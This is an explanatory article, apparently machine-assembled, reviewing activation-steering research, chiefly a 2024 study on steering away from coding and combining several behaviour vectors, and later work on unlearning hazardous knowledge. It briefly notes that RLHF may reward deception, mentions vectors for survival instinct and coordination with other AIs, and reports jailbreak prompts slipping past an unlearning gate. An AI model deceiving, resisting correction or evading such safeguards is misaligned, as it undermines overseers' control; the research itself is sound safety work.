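# Activation steering of broad skills and of several behaviours at once

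## What is activation steering, and what did the 2024 paper set out to test?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. The prompt and the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same. Researchers worked out the main versions of the method in 2023 and tried them on single behaviours such as flattery, refusal or truthfulness. In March 2024 Teun van der Weij, Massimo Poesio and Nandi Schoots published a preprint, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, in which they tested whether the method also works on a skill as broad as coding and on several behaviours at once.

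### How one addition reaches the whole model

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers, one after another. At each layer, the model computes a set of numbers for each token, called activations. Information passes between layers through the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model used in early steering experiments, this vector has 1,600 entries.

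The residual stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the starting encoding plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the total into probabilities for the next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and they note that whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it.

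Steering depends on that persistence. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at layer 13 of a 32-layer model. Every later layer takes the altered stream as input, so what it computes and adds to the stream changes too. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, also carries the change into the streams of later tokens. Once the model produces a different word, that word becomes part of the input for the next one.

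### Making the vector and injecting it

The first step is to make the vector. A standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They ran a model on hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer letter that fits the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. They recorded the activations at that letter, at one chosen layer, and took the average difference:

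v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

The subtraction cancels out whatever the two prompts share, such as topic and wording. The result, v, is the steering vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. A single token is enough because attention has by then gathered information from all the earlier text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this reason for using the last token.

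The second step is to inject it:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is a token's residual stream at the chosen layer, and h′ is the modified value that replaces it as input to the later layers. The injection coefficient c is a single number that sets the strength and direction of the steering, towards the behaviour if c is positive and away from it if c is negative.

In a made-up example with two dimensions, two texts in which a model prefers a small immediate reward have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two in which it prefers to wait have activations (0, 2) and (2, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so the steering vector for short-sightedness is their difference, v = (3, −1). The model then processes a new token whose activation is h = (1, 2).

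| Injection coefficient c | Steered activation h′ | Cosine similarity of h′ and v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 3) | −0.79 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.14 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (7, 0) | 0.95 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity of two vectors, which measures how closely their directions match. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Cosine similarity can also help interpret a model without steering it. Panickssery and colleagues compared a refusal vector with the activations at each token of an answer, and found positive values on phrases like "I cannot help" and negative values on the words describing the hacking request. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure while the model generates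 text to choose the layer for each injection.

In a real model, unlike in the toy example, doubling c does not double the effect, because the layers contain non-linear steps. A large enough push also produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. The effect depends on the layer as well. The length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is a large push in the early layers and a slight one in the last layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues got the strongest effects around layer 13. The layer-13 vector still worked when they added it at many other layers, but the effect fell steeply from about layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

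### Why alignment researchers took an interest

There were already several ways to change a model's behaviour. Prompting changes the text the model reads, fine-tuning trains the weights further on new examples, and weight editing alters selected weights directly, for instance to replace one stored fact. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights, and an experimenter can switch it off for the next run. It can also be adjusted more finely than a prompt, because c can take any value, while a word is either in the prompt or not.

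Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that activation steering requires access to a model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally do not give. They also doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill. That doubt does not apply to the 2024 preprint, which tried to weaken a skill the model already had.

Activation steering was appealing partly because it takes little compute. Making a steering vector requires only forward passes, the ordinary computation of running a model, without the backward passes that training needs. Panickssery and colleagues made a CAA vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same small model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors.

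Steering also adds to the effects of other methods, an advantage that contributors to the forum discussion *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors* stressed. In the CAA experiments, the larger Llama 2 13B Chat was given questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised that to 0.79, and the prompt and the vector together raised it to 0.93. Steering worked less well for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector without a system prompt lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

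Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of making models well behaved, rewards answers that please an annotator. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) observed that some form of deception could be the best strategy under such a reward. Steering the model's internal representation of truth avoids that incentive, but only if the steering vector captures truth and not something correlated with it.

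### One behaviour at a time

Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of a model's attention heads, the separate units inside each attention layer, to find the heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted those heads' activations in the "true" direction while the model answered, rather than shifting the residual stream as a whole. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, so the strength had to balance truthfulness against helpfulness.

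Turner and colleagues introduced a simple method, Activation Addition, which builds a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They also coined the term "injection coefficient". With the love vector added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They speculated early on that steering might also activate two abilities together. A model that learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have no prompt that produces eloquent mathematics, because none of its training text was both, but steering might produce it. Their main experiments changed one property at a time.

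In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed such methods in a wider programme. They proposed studying a network from the top down, through its representations of whole concepts, whereas most interpretability research starts from neurons and the circuits that connect them. They ran separate experiments on concepts including honesty, emotion and power-seeking. CAA then covered seven behaviours relevant to alignment, including refusal, survival instinct and coordination with other AIs, again with a separate vector for each.

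All of this work reported either that steering did little harm elsewhere or that users could balance the harm by choosing the steering strength. The inventors of Activation Addition announced it in a forum post, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, which described broad control over a model's output without damage to its performance on unrelated tokens. They tested for lost knowledge with one vector, about weddings, which barely changed the model's accuracy on factual sentences. But when they steered the sentiment of film reviews, the text became less fluent, scoring 1.5 to 3 times worse on their measure of disfluency.

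CAA can also hurt performance on general-knowledge questions more than the raw scores suggest. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, cut down to two options each. The unsteered 13B model assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They judged the effect insignificant, but guessing scores 0.5 on such questions, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's margin over chance. Later researchers found other problems, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects cases in which steering did nothing or backfired on individual inputs.

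### What the 2024 preprint predicted and found

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots were motivated by the risk that language models have dangerous capabilities and will acquire worse ones. Steering one narrow trait is probably not enough to reduce such risks, because a developer might want to weaken a whole skill or correct several tendencies in the same model. The researchers tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained for dialogue with RLHF. It was also one of the two chat models used in the CAA experiments.

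The 2024 paper made three predictions. The first was that broad skills would be harder to steer than narrow ones. A steering vector is an average, and "coding" covers many languages and tasks whose activations may differ widely, so one direction could fit each of them badly. Activations for Python alone should vary less.

They also expected several behaviours to interfere with one another. The toy example shows how this can happen if a second behaviour has the vector w = (−1, 3). Adding w to v = (3, −1) gives (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each of the originals. The sum pushes along v just 40% as hard as v does alone, and the rest of its length goes in a direction that matches neither vector. Averaging the two vectors keeps the direction of the sum but halves the push.

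The third prediction was that the alignment tax would grow. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses the term for any extra burden of aligning a system, including research effort and delay. The relevant kind here is the performance tax, which is the drop in a model's score on some ability after an alignment method is applied. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. Broad steering could plausibly reduce performance more than narrow steering because a broad skill shares more of its activations with everything else the model does, and each additional vector moves the activations further from their normal range.

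The results supported only some of this. Steering against coding in general worked about as well as steering against Python alone. Merging the vectors for several behaviours, such as myopia and wealth-seeking, into one vector largely failed, but injecting them separately at different layers in the same run looked promising.

The paper's abstract calls steering broader skills "competitive" with steering narrower ones, although the paper is commonly summarised as showing that steering fails on broad skills. People are probably remembering its failure to merge vectors. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the preprint for interference between concepts. Wicaksana and colleagues report both the failed merging and the better results from separate layers, but they describe the merged vectors as "broad-concept" ones.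 That makes the two experiments easy to confuse, because the broad skill was coding and the merged vectors were for traits like myopia. "Competitive" is still a modest claim, since it only compares steering coding with steering Python and would hold even if both interventions were equally blunt.

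## Can steering weaken a broad skill without damaging the rest?

Steering can weaken Llama 2 7B Chat's coding ability more than its ability to handle ordinary text, but it weakens both. The size of this side effect matters as much as the size of the intended effect, because steering could remove a dangerous skill simply by destroying all of the model's abilities.

### The coding experiment

van der Weij and colleagues needed one body of data for the skill they wanted to weaken and another for what the model should keep. They took both from the Pile, a large public collection of internet data, which they split into code and text. A third set, from a collection called CodeParrot, held only Python programs. The split was imperfect, since programs contain comments in English and some of the text may contain code.

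They ran the model on 5,000 samples of each kind, cut to at most 4,096 tokens, and recorded the residual stream at each sample's last token. Averaging these activations gave three vectors per layer, one each for text, code and Python. The steering vector was then

v = (mean activation on text) − (mean activation on code)

with Python in place of code for the narrower test. Adding c·v pushes the model towards text and away from code at once. The samples do not come in matched pairs, as the prompts in CAA do, so the subtraction leaves in every difference of topic and layout. Anything that distinguishes a typical program from a typical web page ends up in v, whether or not it has much to do with skill at programming.

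The researchers tried up to 36 injection coefficients between 0 and 50 at each layer they tested. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct, on 500,000 tokens of text and 500,000 tokens of code or Python, and divided each result by the unsteered model's. They stopped a run once accuracy on code or Python had fallen below 5% of the unsteered model's.

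As a control, the entries of each steering vector were shuffled within its layer. Shuffling keeps the vector's length but changes its direction, so it shows how much damage comes from changing the activations regardless of direction. The shuffled vectors performed about as well as the real vectors from the worse layers, so direction contributed little in those layers, though it did contribute something in the better ones.

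At mild strengths, a 10% drop in accuracy on code came with a drop of about 3% on text. With stronger steering at layer 15, a 40% drop on code came with a 20% drop on text. The stronger steering was therefore less selective, with the ratio of code loss to text loss falling from about 3.3 to 2. If the two points lie on roughly the same curve, the last 30 points lost on code came with 17 points lost on text, a ratio of less than 2.

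Suppose the unsteered model predicts 60% of tokens correctly in both code and text. The mild setting would lower this to 54% on code and 58% on text, and the strong setting to 36% and 48%. A developer who will accept only a small loss on text would get a model that still codes nearly as well as before. The strong setting would reduce accuracy on text by a fifth, twice the 10% tax that Jan Leike thought might already be prohibitive.

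Steering away from code at layer 0 instead made the model better at predicting code. The researchers found this confusing and speculated about copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the probability of a token that earlier layers predicted and that already appears in the context. Steering at layer 0 might stop the early layers from making such predictions, leaving the later heads nothing to suppress. A more mundane possibility is that the last token has gathered hardly any context at layer 0, so the average there mostly reflects which tokens the samples happened to end on.

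### Pruning neurons did better

The coding experiment was an adaptation of an earlier one on selective pruning, which van der Weij and colleagues judged substantially more effective than their own method. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed neurons, the individual units inside a layer, by setting the weights into and out of them to zero. Schoots worked on both papers. To choose the neurons, they gave each one a score:

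score = (mean absolute activation on code) / (mean absolute activation on text + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on text scores about 6 and goes early. They removed 2% of the neurons in the feed-forward parts of the layers (the parts that process each token separately), recalculated the scores, and repeated this 50 times.

| Method and model | Drop on code | Drop on text | Ratio |
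|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Llama 2 7B Chat, mild | 10% | 3% | 3.3 to 1 |
| Steering, Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 15, strong | 40% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| Pruning, OPT-6.7B, mild | 35% | 5% | 7 to 1 |
| Pruning, OPT-6.7B, strong | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |

For the same 20% loss on text, pruning removed twice as much coding accuracy as steering. A plausible reason is that a steering vector shifts every token by the same amount, in prose as well as in code. Removing a neuron that is rarely active on prose has little effect there.

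However, the comparison is not like for like, because Pochinkov and Schoots ran their coding test on other models and used Llama 2 only in a test on toxic comments. Code was easier to separate from text in OPT, which Meta trained with dropout (randomly switching units off during training), than in Pythia, which was trained without it. Some of pruning's advantage may therefore be due to OPT rather than to the method.

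### Was the Python test really narrower?

Steering against Python produced curves much like those for code in general, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They thought both vectors might simply disrupt the model to about the same degree, but the activations at layer 15 were less spread out for Python than for general code, which is evidence against this. They also suggested that Python might make up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, in which case the two tests largely measured the same thing. They could not check this because Meta has not published the training data, so they proposed steering against other programming languages instead.

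The test's design makes overlap likely even if Python's share was modest, because both steering vectors contain the same text average. If programs of any kind lie far from prose, that distance accounts for most of both vectors. For a made-up example in two dimensions, let the text average be (0, 0), general code (10, 0) and Python (10, 3). The steering vectors are then (−10, 0) and (−10, −3), and their cosine similarity is 0.96. Two nearly parallel vectors should have nearly the same effect, even if one skill is much broader than the other.

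The Python test also compared Python only with prose, so a steering vector that ruined the model's Java along with its Python would have scored just as well. Pochinkov and Schoots ran the harder test, trying to remove Python while keeping code in general, and found these harder to separate than code and prose. By that standard, a narrower skill is harder to remove cleanly, because the model has other skills very similar to it.

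Models distinguish between programming languages internally. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports experiments on three code models and five pairs of languages or libraries. Adding a difference between average activations at one layer often switched the model from one language or library to the other, sometimes against an explicit instruction in the prompt. But a preference for a language is much easier to change than competence in it, so a model steered away from Python may still be fully able to write it.

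The 2024 study found that a vector for "prose, not code" and a vector for "prose, not Python" worked about equally well in one 7-billion-parameter model. That is too little evidence to conclude that breadth does not matter.

### From predicted tokens to working programs

Next-token accuracy is a loose measure of programming ability. A model that would have named a variable "total" where the original programmer wrote "sum" is marked wrong, although its program may work, while a misplaced bracket counts as only one wrong token but can break the whole program. Van der Weij and colleagues also thought it unclear whether a 20% reduction in top-1 accuracy on code would reduce the risk from a model with dangerous coding abilities.

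Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead ran the programs that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, wrote for simple Python problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. To find directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones.

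Adding that feature's direction repaired 4.04% of the programs that had failed and broke 14.66% of those that had worked. At those rates, the intervention repairs more programs than it breaks only if the model fails more than about 78% of the problems. An attempt to make programs worse with a different feature took a coefficient of 287, about ten times as large as the first feature's, and the model began repeating the digit 8. An uninformative feature at the same strength also ruined the output, so the damage came from the strength of the steering rather than the choice of feature.

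Removing the helpful direction altogether had a much larger effect. When Tahimic and Cheng edited the weights so that no layer could write along it, 83.6% of the previously correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% when they removed an uninformative direction. This is the best evidence here that a single direction can matter greatly to a broad skill. It doesn't show that the damage was selective, because the comparison was with removing another direction, not with the model's performance on prose. The model often still wrote sensible comments about the problem but then no code, which looks more like a block on producing programs than a loss of knowledge.

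### Raising a skill

Even if steering could weaken coding without damaging other skills, that would not show that it can improve coding. A skill depends on many things, and disturbing any one of them can break it, but improving it requires all of them to work.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger model graded how well each answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

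Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions a model already has but cannot supply knowledge that is not already active in the context. They steered only at layer 15, and some behaviours might respond better at other layers. Impersonation is also very different from programming. Still, if their account is right, coding ability should be hard to improve with a simple averaged vector, because it depends on a lot of specific knowledge, but it could be easy to weaken.

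Training steering vectors, rather than computing them by averaging activations, has substantially improved mathematical performance. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and left the model's weights unchanged. With these vectors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, close to the 43.8 it reached with full fine-tuning. The original model scored 14.3 with the same random sampling of tokens.

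The gain is less impressive than it looks. The untrained model reached 24.8 when it always chose its most probable token, so more than a third of the improvement could come from less random output. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at the last layer alone, about three quarters of its benefit came from making the model begin its answer with the word "To". They got the same benefit by adding that word to the prompt.

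### Does a broad skill have a single direction?

Work on simpler behaviours supports the worry behind the 2024 hypothesis, that a single direction may fit a broad skill badly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual training examples point the same way, and is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction. Measuring how closely these differences align for coding would test the 2024 hypothesis more directly than comparing two accuracy curves does.

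Whether steering works may also depend less on how broad a concept is than on whether the model's own output step can decode it from the steered layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the concept is absent from a layer's activations, no steering at that layer can work. If it is present but only a non-linear method can decode it, steering with a difference of averages fails. If the output step can decode it, a difference of averages succeeds. This last property closely predicted steering success across 24 simple concepts in five models (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). For example, which continent a place belongs to was easy to steer, but whether a number is odd or even was not, though neither concept is broad. Billa tested only one-token answers, and coding has no single answer token to check.

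There may also be too many directions for a skill, rather than too few. A 2024 forum report described hundreds of vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a small chat model write code. Averages of several of these vectors mostly did not, perhaps partly because averaging such vectors produces a shorter one. If the model itself uses many directions to write code, subtracting one would leave the others in place. Results for mathematics were different in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. In each of two layers, they trained a replacement vector at right angles to the original, and neither replacement worked as well.

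The most informative results on reasoning come from treating it as a set of habits. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found mostly distinct directions for habits such as backtracking and testing an example, and adding or subtracting each vector made its habit more or less frequent. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) then tried to build the whole skill from such parts in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They paired each base model with a version further trained to reason step by step, and trained 5 to 15 vectors for the base model, one for each kind of reasoning step. During a run, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when.

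Steering at only about 5–12% of tokens closed roughly 76% of the gap between the base models and the reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks when the reasoning models had been trained with reinforcement learning. The figure was 11% when they had been trained to imitate another model's worked answers. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Their method is a poor way to improve a model, because the better model has to run alongside it to determine when to steer. But it suggests that a broad skill can consist of several directions and a schedule for using them, which a single constant vector cannot reproduce.

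### Steering only where the skill is in use

Timing also matters when weakening a skill. The usual test case is hazardous knowledge, which researchers measure with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. The aim is to lower the WMDP score towards chance without changing the score on MMLU, the general exam.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, found that plain steering could not weaken hazardous knowledge without also weakening general knowledge. As they increased the steering coefficient in two 7-billion-parameter models, scores on WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and MMLU (general knowledge) either both held steady or both fell. However, their steering vector represented truthfulness, so there was little reason for it to affect hazardous knowledge in particular.

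Dang and colleagues also trained the weights so that hazardous text produced shifted activations and ordinary text did not. With the truthfulness vector as the shift, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4 to 28.2 and its MMLU score from 58.4 to 54.9. With a random vector, the scores were 25.6 and 55.9, slightly better on both. The choice of direction made little difference as long as the shift applied only to hazardous text.

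*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result without changing the weights. The method sorts the material to suppress into clusters by topic and computes a vector for each. A small separate model then compares each incoming question with the clusters. If the question is close enough to one, the method turns the activations away from that cluster's direction while keeping their length the same. Otherwise, the question passes through the unmodified model.

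On the hacking questions in WMDP, this lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 43.10 to 26.47, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while MMLU fell from 58.90 to 58.05. These are relative drops of 39% and 1.4%, a far better ratio than the 2 to 1 in the coding experiment, although exam questions and next-token accuracy are different measures. In a separate test on facts about fictional authors, Turani and colleagues removed the gate and applied one vector to every input, and the smallest model's general usefulness fell to zero.

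In the test on fictional authors, steering the model when the gate fired produced more forgetting than having it simply refuse. Steering scored 0.68 on the paper's scale of how much a model has forgotten, while refusal scored 0.13, and the model that refused still assigned high probability to the supposedly forgotten answers.

The gate is also the weak point. It activated on 86% of the questions about the forgotten authors, but on only 74% when the researchers put those questions inside common jailbreak prompts, so about a quarter of the jailbreak versions reached the original model. The knowledge also stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the gate.

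## Can several steering vectors be used at once?

Several steering vectors can work in the same run, but each usually has less effect than it has alone, and the model's text often becomes less coherent. Van der Weij and colleagues got better results by injecting five vectors at different layers than by merging them into one, and later researchers have cited this as a reason to keep vectors at separate layers. However, the merged and separate vectors differed in strength as well as location, and retests from 2026 give only inconsistent support for using separate layers.

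### Five behaviours, each steered alone

The five behaviours were myopia, wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy, which means giving the answer that suits the user's politics. The two-option test questions came from a public set released in 2022. One myopia question offers a choice between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 in a month. Each prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model's next token was its choice. The researchers measured the matching score, which is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that fits the behaviour.

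For each behaviour, they used 500 of about 1,000 questions to make a steering vector with CAA, 200 to tune it and the rest to test it. They tuned each vector with a grid search over eight layers and 14 injection coefficients from 0.5 to 300, run separately for adding and subtracting the vector. They looked for the setting that moved the matching score furthest from the unsteered model's.

To keep broken models out of the results, the researchers discarded any setting at which more than 5% of the outputs were not one of the two options. They also discarded settings with mode collapse, where the steered model gives nearly the same answer to every question, using a threshold of 95% for a single answer. The answers that matched the behaviour were evenly split between the two options, so a model that always answers "A" scores about 0.5 and shows no preference for the behaviour.

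Layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four of the vectors shifted the matching score in both directions, by varying amounts. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect, which the researchers attributed to their choice of political questions. The later experiments therefore combined four working vectors with the sycophancy vector, which disturbed the activations without visible benefit.

### Merging the vectors, then separating them

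The researchers merged the five vectors in eight ways. They either summed the vectors or took their mean, either multiplied each vector by its tuned coefficient first or left it unscaled, and either added or subtracted the result. They injected these variants at a single layer.

At layer 15, only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even that was erratic. Adding the weighted sum changed the myopia score more than the myopia vector did alone, but subtracting it made the model more myopic than it was without steering. Wealth seeking no longer had a substantial effect under any variant. The effect on opposition to immigration was generally reversed, with addition lowering the matching score and subtraction raising it. Some variants caused mode collapse.

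To steer five behaviours at once, the researchers injected the myopia vector at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and anti-immigration at 15. They multiplied all five vectors by one global coefficient, which they varied from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They had expected the injections to interfere with one another, because adding a vector at layer 11 changes the activations at layer 12, where the next vector is added.

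Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as strongly as when each was steered alone. The other two working vectors, for immigration and agreeableness, were weak and unstable. Steering on immigration worked only at small coefficients, where agreeableness moved the wrong way. As the coefficient grew, the scores converged on 0.5, a sign of mode collapse. The alignment tax was small at moderate strengths. At coefficients of −1 and +1, top-1 accuracy on 500,000 tokens of text and code fell by a couple of percentage points.

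The researchers concluded that adding the vectors at separate layers disturbs each behaviour's activations less than merging them does. But they never varied which layer they used for each behaviour, so the effect of the layer is hard to separate from the effect of the behaviour. Steering still worked for the two behaviours with the earliest layers, but humans had written the questions for those two, while language models had written them for the other three. Myopia had also done best in the merged test, so it may just be easy to steer.

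### The merged vectors got smaller doses

Van der Weij and colleagues acknowledged that merging might work with other settings, and their published coefficients suggest this is a serious possibility. A vector's dose is the number that multiplies it after any averaging. The table compares the tuned doses for adding at layer 15 with the doses that each kind of merging delivers. Van der Weij and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves.

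| Behaviour | Tuned alone | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti-immigration | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wealth seeking | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Myopia | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |

An unweighted mean applies every vector with a coefficient of 0.2, which is below every tuned coefficient and a tenth of the one for myopia. The smallest coefficient in the grid search was 0.5. The weighted mean also weakens each vector, to a fifth of its tuned coefficient. Four of the eight variants were means, and these would probably have had weak effects even if the vectors had not interfered with each other.

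Low steering strength can explain a missing effect, but not a reversed effect or mode collapse. The weighted sum also worked poorly, even though it applied each vector at its full tuned strength.

The simultaneous test also had more chances to succeed than the merged test. It covered 81 values of the global coefficient, including zero, so it was likely to include a good strength for a given behaviour. The merged test used only four fixed recipes for adding and four for subtracting.

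Where the vectors are added may matter less than it seems, because additions to the residual stream persist. The vectors from layers 11 to 14 are normally still in the stream at layer 15, so with a global coefficient of 1, the stream after layer 15 contains roughly the unweighted sum from the merged test. The two methods still differ because each vector was made from its own layer's activations, and layer 12 can respond to the myopia vector before the other four are added. Only a test that gave the merged vector the same doses and the same range of strengths could show how much these differences matter.

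### Why added vectors interfere

The interference between two added vectors depends on the angle between them. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is s, their sum has a component of 1 + s along each, so a negative s weakens both.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured these angles for vectors representing tones of voice, at layer 14 of a small Llama model. The vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, perhaps because experts in the training text tend to explain at length. Casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46. If the vectors in each pair had equal length, the effects would be:

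| Pair | Cosine similarity | Push along each vector, sum | Push along each vector, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Two vectors at right angles | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

Summing the steering vectors shifts the output barely half as far as intended toward concise and expert tones, but almost 50% too far toward casual and empathetic ones, so no single coefficient corrects both errors.

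Unequal vector lengths make this worse. Ghasemi and colleagues found that among a set of personality traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Suppose two vectors have lengths 1 and 2.8 and a cosine similarity of −0.45. Their sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter vector, so adding both steers the model away from the shorter vector's trait. Something like this could have caused the reversals in the 2024 experiment, where the tuned doses for adding vectors differed by up to a factor of four, but this is a guess because van der Weij and colleagues did not report the angles between their vectors.

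The angles between steering vectors also change with depth. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another. Moving a merged vector to a different layer therefore changes how its components interfere with each other.

They also tested plain summing with a strength tuned for each combination, choosing the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. On the small Llama model, 95% of the target tones improved with one tone, 49% with two and 35% with three. Merging can thus fail even when the overall strength is tuned, at least when the same coefficient scales all the vectors.

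### Where separate layers worked

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, applied their vectors at separate layers because of the 2024 result. They steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to follow two instructions at once, such as using a format and keeping to a length limit, or writing in lowercase and avoiding a given word. Compliance with both instructions improved in each pairing. They did not try merging the vectors, so the study shows that using separate layers can work, but not that it works better than merging.

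Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, ran a larger test on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They combined vectors for the language of the answer, for conciseness and for a behaviour related to refusal. They first tuned the layer and strength of each vector separately. The language vector worked best in an early layer and the other two in a middle layer, for example layers 6 and 14 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

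Combining the language and refusal-related vectors beat written instructions on average in all four models. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally did worse than written instructions, and the results varied more from one language to another. Kang and colleagues link this to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors in later layers, though all the vectors were close to right angles with one another. They call the evidence preliminary, and in their data the angle between two vectors did not always predict how well the combination worked.

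Their test of all three vectors is more informative about merging. Both behaviour vectors worked best at the same layer, so the researchers summed them there, each at its full tuned strength, and injected the language vector at an earlier layer. This combination beat written instructions in all four models, although the results varied more than with two vectors. The instructions were a fairly weak baseline, because the models often refused when given only those. Still, the two behaviour vectors did not cancel each other when summed at one layer, where they were nearly at right angles and neither had been weakened by averaging.

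### Where separate layers damaged the text

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, got much worse results with writing styles such as archaic language, rhetorical questions or a sharply critical tone. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model graded each text from 0 to 100 on coherence and on how well it expressed the target traits. The researchers treated coherence scores below 75 as a problem. The table shows the results of using two vectors at once, with losses measured relative to steering one trait at a time.

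| Method | Trait points lost, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Trait points lost, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Sum, with overlap removed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Mean of tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

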